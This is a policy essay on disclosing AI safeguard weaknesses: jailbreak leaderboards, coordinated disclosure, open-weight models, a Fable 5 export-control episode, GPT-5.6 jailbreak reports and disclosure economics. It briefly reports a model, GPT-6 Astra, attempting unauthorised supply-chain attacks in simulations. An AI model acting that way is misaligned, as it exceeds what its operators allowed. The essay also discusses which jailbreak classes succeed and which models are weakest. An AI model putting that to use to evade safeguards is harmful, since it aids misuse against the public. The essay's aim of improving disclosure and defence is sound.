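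A ranking helps attackers more when testing is slow. Suppose only one of five models is weak, and an expert needs two weeks to find out whether they can break a model's safeguards. An expert who tests the models in random order will spend an average of four weeks on the others before reaching the weak one. In the invented example used earlier to estimate harm, half of the remaining attackers give up every four weeks, so a ranking that saved four weeks would double the number who finish.

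### The debate before AI

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers that gave rise to a rule for designing them. As Petitcolas states it in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, the security of a cipher system must depend only on the choice of keys, and everything else should be considered public knowledge. The rule advises designers to assume that the enemy already has the system, but it doesn't oblige them to disclose it.

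If a cipher key leaks, its owner can replace it, and the stolen key becomes useless for new messages. AI safeguards have nothing quite like a key, because a classifier's weak spots are spread through everything it learned, and retraining may remove some and leave others. Developers can still follow Kerckhoffs's advice by having people who know the rules test their safeguards, as OpenAI did when it showed AISI the exact wording of its policy.

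The legal scholar Peter Swire asked why computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". In his 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he answers by sorting disclosures into four cases, according to how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
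|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: program code that outsiders can check for flaws |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a base's booby traps | Information sharing: details of a new fraud, which banks tell one another but not the public |

Swire thought secrecy works best against a first attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but others soon learn to walk around it. Computer attackers can easily probe a system many times and tell one another what they find, so hidden traps protect it poorly. Secrecy works better for a hidden camera, because an intruder can come and go without learning that it is there.

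AI developers use both visible and hidden defences. Attackers can see when a request is blocked and try something else, but they can't see silent monitoring. A developer therefore reveals little by publishing how often its classifiers block a known attack, since attackers can measure that themselves. It would reveal much more by publishing which patterns of use trigger an account review.

Swire's model doesn't settle close cases. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that the model rates its factors as high or low, without numbers. Two people can therefore agree with the model and still disagree about where a particular jailbreak report belongs.

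### Coordinated disclosure

Software researchers and companies reached a compromise known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a limited time to repair it, and then publishes, so the company cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Since 1988, a coordination centre called CERT/CC has taken such reports, helped companies repair flaws they share, and published advisories after the fix.

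Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave want the same system for jailbreaks. The rules now vary even within one company. Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement, and publish it once both sides agree on timing. Participants in its bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks need Anthropic's consent to reveal any they find, even after they have been fixed.

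Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. An independent clearinghouse would eventually receive the reports, coordinate repairs and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

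### Why AI may differ from software

The compromise in software depends on quick and complete repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to assume that the same would hold in their field. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed their arguments from computer security.

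Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically, but other fields have no such remedy. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Publication gave burglars a method, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks, which was expensive for most building owners.

Many misuses of AI exploit habits that are just as hard to change. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people trust familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

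That conclusion doesn't directly apply to safeguard reports. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with research that attackers could use as a tool, such as a model that writes fake news, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in a product its maker can often change. Their framework also leaves out benefits other than security, such as holding companies to account. Their tests are still useful for deciding which details of a jailbreak to publish.

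### Can the developer patch it?

A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once, but people disagree about how well this works. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 falls between these positions, since OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak AISI reported but AISI kept finding others.

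Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, May 2026) reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist that jailbreak before release. Now only companies that host the model can add protection, so private copies will stay unprotected. A working jailbreak prompt for such a model could therefore help attackers for years.

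### Does it work on other models?

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, attackers can learn about all of them from a report on one. A guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that then worked on leading systems. An embargo that ends when the first company fixes its model may therefore be too short for the others.

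Other developers can use the same information to test their own models, but only if someone shares it with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say existing bounty agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on two companies' models may report it to the second company. Secrecy could leave that company exposed to an attack its rival has already blocked.

### Would attackers find it anyway?

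Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. More skilled people already know it or can work it out, and less skilled people can't apply it.

The size of this zone depends on what the report contains. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that anyone could find the building blocks of some of its successful jailbreaks with about 15 minutes of searching. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the terrorist group Boko Haram has reportedly trained members of different cells in jailbreaking. Such attackers would learn little from a statement that role-play attacks often work, but a finished universal jailbreak would help them much more because they could copy it.

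Testers sometimes justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone could excuse publishing by pointing to everyone else. They suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow.

The field has no common rule yet about what to publish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons from a named model. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another public index that includes a test of whether refusals withstand common attack techniques. If one group withholds its figures for each model while others publish theirs, attackers can still find a weak model. Withholding them then mainly protects details that no one else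 has measured.

### Four levels of detail

Whether defenders learn more than attackers depends on how specific the report is.

| Level | What an attacker gains | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate strength of a named model | Which model to try first | Customers and regulators can compare models, but the developer doesn't learn what to repair |
| Results by domain | Which subjects the model protects poorly | The developer and government testers know where to concentrate |
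| Bypass class | Which kind of attack to develop | Developers can generate training examples, and rivals can check their own models |
| Working prompt | A usable attack, until someone blocks it | The developer can reproduce the attack and confirm the repair |

An overall score for the strength of a model's safeguards is usually the safest level of detail to publish. Attackers can often find a very weak model by trying a few, whereas a hospital or government department choosing a supplier can't easily run thousands of attacks. But when all the models are strong and testing them takes weeks, ranking them by score saves attackers that work.

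A working jailbreak prompt belongs in Swire's information-sharing case. The developer needs it, and other affected developers probably do too, but customers can't use it to fix the model. The public's one good reason to want it is to check that the tester is telling the truth, and an auditor can do that without publishing the prompt.

The two middle levels are harder to judge because they reveal more together than separately. "This model is weaker on explosives than on biology" is fairly vague, and so is "structured formats often work". An attacker learns more from the success rate of one class of attack, in one domain, against one named model.

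MLCommons avoided publishing results for specific combinations of system, hazard and attack. It tested eight systems in 11 hazard categories and has usable results for seven attack categories, which makes 616 possible combinations. It published 26 separate totals instead, one for each system, each hazard category and each attack category. An attacker might guess that a system with a poor overall grade also has weak safeguards in the weapons category, but could be wrong.

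A developer can reduce the risk by repairing a class of bypass before describing it in general terms. The description is then less useful to attackers but still useful to rivals and researchers. This works only if the repair covers more than the exact wording of the reported prompt. For an open-weight model, the description may never become safe to publish.

### The policies of MLCommons and FAR.AI

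Both groups withhold working prompts and let selected outsiders examine the full evidence. They differ most on whether to publish how well a named model's safeguards work in each domain.

| | MLCommons, October 2026 | FAR.AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open-weight systems | Four leading hosted models |
| Overall result for each model | Grade and Resilience Gap | Number of universal jailbreaks and average cost |
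| Result for each model by domain | Withheld | Published |
| Techniques | Success rates by category across all systems, with the specific attacks withheld | General descriptions, with some techniques in the results labelled only by number |
| Notice to developers | 14 days before publication | Unredacted report before publication |
| Access to the full evidence | Authorised auditors and researchers | Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, on request |

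Part of the difference comes from the models tested. Timm and colleagues tested hosted models, so the companies that received FAR.AI's early warning could fix their safeguards before attackers read the report. MLCommons tested models that anyone can download. For these, a warning can protect future versions but not existing copies. Maple and colleagues say disclosure is especially risky when no central party can patch the system.

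FAR.AI hasn't followed that distinction strictly, because it also published results by domain for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That breakdown gave attackers little extra help, since the safeguards failed almost every time in every domain and no domain stood out as the weakest.

The two groups also want different things from publication. FAR.AI wants to pressure developers with weak safeguards. It argues that attackers refused by one model will try others, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest models. If other companies already defend against every kind of weakness it found, as FAR.AI says, naming the weak model gives customers a reason to demand a fix. MLCommons wants a benchmark that buyers and regulators can use for years, and it would lose their trust if it published rankings that later proved wrong.

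### Too uncertain to publish

MLCommons had another reason to withhold each system's results by hazard. It had adopted a member organisation's proposal to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error. The October benchmark couldn't meet that rule because it used only 24 original prompts per hazard and its graders made too many mistakes of a kind that an ordinary margin of error doesn't include.

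If a system gives unsafe answers to three of 24 plain prompts, its measured rate is 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 31%. With a sample this small, most differences between the eight systems on a single hazard could be due to chance. Testing each prompt with 11 attacks produces more answers, but they still concern the same 24 requests.

FAR.AI's prices by domain might not have met the same rule, since its two ways of calculating them gave different answers about whether cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest domain. A wrong ranking may mislead attackers as well as developers, but a public safety report shouldn't rely on misleading attackers.

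Once its measurements improve, MLCommons plans to report some hazards in more detail than others. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything more specific than results pooled across systems. The worst outcomes would be catastrophic, and attackers lack specialised knowledge as well as materials. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each system in future, because child-safety experts advised that these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. Both hazards are extremely serious, but defenders can do more with detailed results on child sexual exploitation.

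### Keeping the test from developers

Testers also keep details secret to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. Maple and colleagues cite research which found that most public AI benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. MLCommons therefore hides the names of its attacks, the transformed prompts and which AI models grade the answers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

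This concern influenced which models MLCommons tested. A hosted model's developer receives every prompt a tester sends and may be able to keep it, so MLCommons used open-weight models, which let it control who stored the prompts. It also wanted to avoid terms of service that may forbid such attacks.

Whether a tester should tell the developer depends on the reason for secrecy. A tester should hide a jailbreak from the public to keep it from criminals, but give it to the developer as soon as possible. If the secrecy is meant to keep a test valid, the tester has to hide the test from the developer too.

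Testers can deal with this by giving the developer only some of their attacks, then retesting with all of them. Suppose a tester has 100 attacks that each succeed 20% of the time, and gives the developer 50. After the repair, the disclosed attacks succeed 1% of the time and the others 15%. The developer has fixed the problems it was shown but has only slightly improved its defenses against other attacks. If both rates had fallen to 2%, the repair would have worked well beyond the disclosed attacks. FAR.AI gave developers its unredacted report but says it deliberately held back some attacks from its testing.

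Testers should therefore say which reason applies to each thing they withhold. An outsider can check a claim about test security by asking whether the tester replaces old items and lets auditors see them. A claim that details would help attackers is harder to check, and companies can misuse it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes Swire's 2006 sequel, which treats security and competitive advantage as largely separate influences on what an organisation discloses. A company could keep an embarrassing success rate secret for competitive reasons and claim that it did so for security.

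### What happened after publication

There seems to be no public evidence that published safeguard figures have changed attackers' behaviour. This is weak reassurance, since an attacker who used a leaderboard to pick a model would have no reason to say so.

The figures reach a wide audience, sometimes inaccurately. Three days after FAR.AI's launch, *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for $58"; Antipov, 2026) reported the results. The $58 was actually FAR.AI's average spending per universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's redactions kept the method out of such coverage, but they couldn't prevent a misleading headline.

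The evidence about fixes is a little better. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI and Google made fixes after FAR.AI tested GPT-5 and disclosed a benchmark on whether models will attempt to persuade people. This is FAR.AI's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of publication from the effect of working directly with the companies.

Public criticism may also have pushed Grok's developer to improve the model's security. Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 on F5 Labs' security index in July 2026, the lowest among the latest flagship models. The newer Grok 4.7 High has since scored 93.31, close to the top. FAR.AI published its leaderboard between those two results, but the company may already have planned the work, and it could also have been responding to private warnings or F5 Labs' own public scores.

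Some of Grok's improvement certainly came before the leaderboard. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, which was released before FAR.AI published anything about either model. In most other domains, the newer model was no better or worse. If such an improvement had come a few weeks later, comparing scores before and after publication would have made it look like an effect of the leaderboard.

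Private reports don't reliably lead to repairs either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Nine months later, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could break a newer Grok model's safeguards in the chemical domain for about $100, though not necessarily through the same weakness. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes an earlier case in which researchers told companies about a flaw in their commercial language systems and got little response. When a company ignores private warnings, publishing a figure like FAR.AI's may be the only way left to press for a repair.

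Publishing a weakness doesn't guarantee a fix. DeepSeek left a published jailbreak unpatched, so attackers kept a working prompt and users were no better protected. An aggregate score would have warned users about the model without giving attackers the prompt.

Developers could check whether rankings attract attackers. SpaceXAI, for example, could compare how many serious jailbreak attempts Grok received in the month before July 29 and the month after. A rise on Grok but not on Claude or GPT would suggest that attackers had followed the ranking, although some of the extra attempts would come from researchers and curious users. The companies have the records to make this comparison, but none appears to have published one.

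## Are developers punished for admitting weaknesses?

Developers may keep such records private because they fear how governments, customers and journalists would react to bad news. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is weaker evidence for that fear than it seems. Anthropic had said openly that its safeguards were imperfect, and the model was suspended three days after launch, but the US government acted on a weakness that another company had found, not on anything Anthropic had admitted. A month later, OpenAI disclosed more serious weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and kept the model on the market.

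### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company about the findings.

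On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, not just Anthropic's. Accounts differ on how this began. *Fable 5被封禁前24小时* ("The 24 hours before the Fable 5 ban"), which 张 (Zhang) compiled from press reports, says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

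On June 12, the National Security Agency assessed Amazon's findings, and about six senior officials took part in three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The officials wanted him to withdraw the model and help them fix the weakness. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, and the government gave the company 90 minutes.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

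In its statement that evening, Anthropic argued that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company wrote that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it recalled every model with a weakness like this.

Anthropic's later tests supported the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it by running the same models.

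Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards on a model the government had forced off the market.

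### The government's account

Officials mostly blamed Anthropic's response to the finding. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had warned Anthropic and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior official made a similar complaint (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). People close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details of the weakness and that the company never refused to fix anything.

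The two sides also disagree about how serious the bypass was. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report exposed no such abilities. The officials may have meant other findings, but they didn't name the other five companies or describe what those companies had found.

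Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other departments hadn't reviewed the decision and that the rules didn't require them to.

Most independent comment was critical. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders had lost a useful tool. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* also describes European politicians citing the shutdown as a reason to rely less on American technology. Lawyers doubted the order was legal. Export rules cover the release of technology,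 but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees its source code or parameters. A legal technology company sued the government on June 23.

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* was less one-sided. It agreed that nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, but also noted that Amodei had warned in 2023 that a jailbreak could be a matter of "life or death". A company that issues such warnings will find it harder to persuade officials that a particular jailbreak is minor.

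### What the government punished

Anthropic lost its product because of a bypass that outsiders had found and reported. Amazon would presumably have found the same weakness even if Anthropic had published nothing about its safeguards. A US official told the Financial Times that a patch could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The episode shows that a developer can be severely harmed by having a known bypass, but not that disclosing one causes such harm.

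One official's complaint in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blurs this distinction. The official said Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said so at launch, and every other leading developer knows the same about its own models. If officials hold that knowledge only against the companies that admit it, they punish companies for being candid.

Anthropic's openness about what the model could do may have hurt the company more than admitting weaknesses in its safeguards. It had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so any weakness in them sounded alarming. A developer can avoid this problem by playing down its model's abilities, but that would leave the public less informed about the danger.

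Earlier disputes make the case harder to interpret. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models, though the White House says that dispute played no part. Officials had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the launch, after learning that a foreign company with alleged links to China had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. If another company had the same bypass, officials might have called and given it a week to fix the problem.

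### The reaction to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model is the closest comparison. On June 25, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the government wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the government asked because of the model's advanced capabilities, which both sides considered "on par" with those of Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request but said it would have preferred a different kind of release.

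Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the limits were gone by July 8. A White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one. The next day, OpenAI published its system card, which covered AISI's universal jailbreaks.

The card contains other unflattering results. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity examples. In another test, run without that system, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5.

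| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A bypass that Anthropic calls narrow | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| Who found it | Amazon researchers, after release | AISI, before general release |
| Developer's first response | Disputed that it was serious | Worked to fix the reported jailbreaks |
| How the public learned of it | The government had already acted | OpenAI published it |
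| Government action | Export controls for 18 days | Limited release before the card, no export controls after it |

Officials did not act against GPT-5.6, although its reported jailbreaks were much more serious, or against GPT-5.5, although AISI had publicly reported a universal jailbreak of that model in the spring. This suggests they were not punishing disclosure itself, but it is weak evidence that candour is safe. OpenAI had already accepted a limited release and was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. Its chief executive sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit in June while Anthropic's models were offline.

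Press coverage of OpenAI's disclosures was fairly mild. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 its own subheading but led with the model's hacking ability. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the newer card's approach to defensive work with the Fable bypass, which he summed up as "fix this code".

There is little public evidence of how customers reacted to the GPT-5.6 card. Bracy reports that after the Fable shutdown, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to plan for AI models suddenly becoming unavailable. Business customers may therefore worry more about how a government reacts to a published jailbreak than about the jailbreak itself.

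### Why silence should look like bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument that companies shouldn't be able to hide poor quality by staying silent. Suppose safeguards have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, every developer knows its own score, and anyone who publishes must tell the truth. If every developer stays silent, buyers will assume an average score of 50, so those above 50 gain by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers can therefore treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

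This result depends on publishing being free, on every developer having a score to publish, and on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure is costly, for example because it helps rivals. If publishing does as much damage as losing c points, a developer with score q publishes only if q − c is higher than the score buyers assume for silent companies. When everyone below a cut-off q* stays silent, that assumed score is q*/2, so

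q* − c = q*/2, which gives q* = 2c.

With a cost of 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent.

In 1985, Ronald Dye considered companies that may have no information to disclose. Buyers can't tell a developer that hasn't tested its safeguards from one that is hiding a bad result. If a share u of developers has no test results, the cut-off in this example is

q* = 100√u / (1 + √u).

The table shows how each departure from the ideal case changes who stays silent.

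| Departure from the ideal case | Developers with results who stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only the very worst |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points | Those below 20 |
| One reader in three assumes silent developers are average | Those below 25 |
| One developer in four has no test results | Those below 33 |

All three problems affect AI safeguards. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that attackers might find useful. That is a real reason to withhold them, but outsiders can't tell whether a missing figure is dangerous or just embarrassing. Many readers also don't know which figures to expect, so they won't notice when one is missing.

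Developers can also choose which measurements to publish. Suppose each developer runs five unrelated tests, is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 on each, and publishes only its best result. The average published score will be about 83, although the average across all tests is 50. A developer that publishes all five results will usually look worse than its rivals, even if its safeguards are just as good.

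Dye's model also suggests a harmful side effect of the Fable suspension. If a government punishes companies for bypasses they know about, some may decide not to look for any. In the example, if the share of developers without test results rises from a quarter to a half, the share that publishes falls from 50% to about 29%. Developers who stop looking would also know less about their own weaknesses, which is worse for safety than a missing figure in a system card.

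### Evidence from other industries

Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) compared 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% higher US box-office revenue, after allowing for other differences between the films. Apparently, some filmgoers didn't treat the lack of early reviews as a bad sign. Large companies choosing an AI supplier are probably more suspicious than filmgoers, but AI safeguards are also harder to understand than films.

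Companies that suffer cyberattacks face a choice closer to that of AI developers. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that US companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld but others later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month after a disclosed attack and by about five times as much, 3.6%, in the month when people discovered a withheld one.

The gap probably exaggerates the penalty for hiding an attack, because companies seem to have withheld the more serious ones. A company deciding whether to disclose an attack also has to consider how likely it is to be found out. If disclosing costs 0.7% and being exposed costs 3.6%, silence is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below about 19%. AI developers face a much higher chance, because anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks.

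Hospitals provide more encouraging evidence. From 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the programme took full effect. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. But admitting mistakes didn't lead to the surge in lawsuits that hospitals often fear.

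The hospital also offered money along with its admission. A developer does something similar when it publishes a jailbreak together with a tested fix. Publishing only a failure rate leaves customers to deal with the problem.

### The risk of claiming too much

Developers can also face legal action for overstating how safe their products are. US law forbids companies to mislead consumers about things that affect their decisions, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied this rule to security claims. In 2020, it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to set up a security programme.

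AI companies now face similar pressure. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued it in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built leading protections for young users. CBS News reported the same month that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law.

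The state suits mainly concern harm to users and the people around them, not jailbreaks, and no court has ruled in these cases that a claim about misuse safeguards was deceptive. But the same legal argument could apply to a developer that advertises "robust" safeguards while its own testers break them every week. A statement like "Our testers found a universal jailbreak in six hours" is much harder to call misleading, as long as it is true and the developer doesn't obscure it with broader promises.

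Employees' internal criticisms can increase a company's legal risk if it exaggerates its security in public. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, it quoted such criticisms to argue that a reassuring security statement on the company's website was misleading. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claims about that statement proceed, and the agency dropped them the following year. A company could respond to such a case by publishing the weaknesses its staff know about, or by telling staff to stop writing them down, which would leave it with fewer records of what to fix.

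### AISI's access to new models

Much of the public evidence about safeguards comes from AISI, which can test only what developers give it. On September 24, 2026, two days after the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time that month Anthropic hadn't submitted a model. Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared, so their own reasons aren't known.

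A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That explanation is about who tests first, not what AISI publishes. AISI had already published unwelcome results, including its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and a company might welcome a reason to avoid more. But there is no report that publication played a part.

AISI still had access to at least one important model that month. On September 28, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which describes tests it ran before the model's release. In simulations with the cyber classifiers turned off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The report came out after Politico's story, so its publication can't have prompted the White House request, though officials could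 have known the results earlier.

If US testers go first and then share the models, AISI's testing is only delayed. But if they don't share them, the public loses a tester that has often published its findings, and developers would have more control over which weaknesses become public, even if they never asked for that control.

### How to make candour less costly

A common format would help with selective reporting. If every developer had to publish the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, readers would notice if one left it out, and seven hours would look less alarming beside other developers' figures of five and nine. But the format wouldn't protect the developer with the worst figure, and companies would concentrate on whatever it measured.

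The law could require developers to use the format, so that none suffers for being the only one to publish. But the requirement could backfire if it covered only what a company already knows. The legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 2012 that compulsory disclosure can discourage companies from investigating their products' risks, because they can no longer keep bad results to themselves. The law should therefore require testing as well as disclosure.

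The rules would also have to cover the right companies. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. But in August the administration was planning security reviews only for closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Those reviews would leave out open-weight models, whose safeguards AISI broke fastest in its tests.

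The process matters as much as the duties, because a developer can't predict the consequences of admitting a weakness if officials decide case by case. The June 2 executive order asked developers to share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't share them. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that the controls on Anthropic had turned voluntary review into required oversight. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules for everyone.

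When an independent tester publishes the results, a developer can't leave out an embarrassing measure, and it doesn't look unusually weak for having volunteered one. The dispute over AISI's access shows that this approach is limited when testing is voluntary. A tester would need a legal right to examine each model and publish a summary, and AISI has no such right over American companies.

Aviation offers a model for protecting people who disclose safety problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will usually waive the penalty, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system so that the FAA doesn't receive the reporter's name.

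An AI regulator could similarly promise not to suspend a model over a reported jailbreak while the developer was fixing it on schedule. It would need an exception for jailbreaks too dangerous to leave open. Otherwise, a company could release a model with weak safeguards and avoid suspension by reporting the jailbreaks. A severity scale like the one Anthropic is drafting could help define which jailbreaks fall under the exception.

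Such a promise would have to cover weaknesses that outsiders report to the developer as well as those it finds itself. Amazon told Anthropic about the Fable bypass before Jassy told the government, so a rule limited to a developer's own discoveries wouldn't have applied. A rule covering both could have given Anthropic a fixed time to train its new classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, and given the government a clear reason to act if Anthropic refused.

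## What would a complete report contain, and who should check it?

A regulator can protect developers that report their weaknesses only if everyone agrees on what a full report includes. The sample report below would fit on one page. The developer (Northgate), the model (Larkspur 2) and all the figures are fictional.

### A specimen report

**INVENTED EXAMPLE: Northgate's Larkspur 2, safeguards against cyber misuse. Issue 1, November 9, 2026.**

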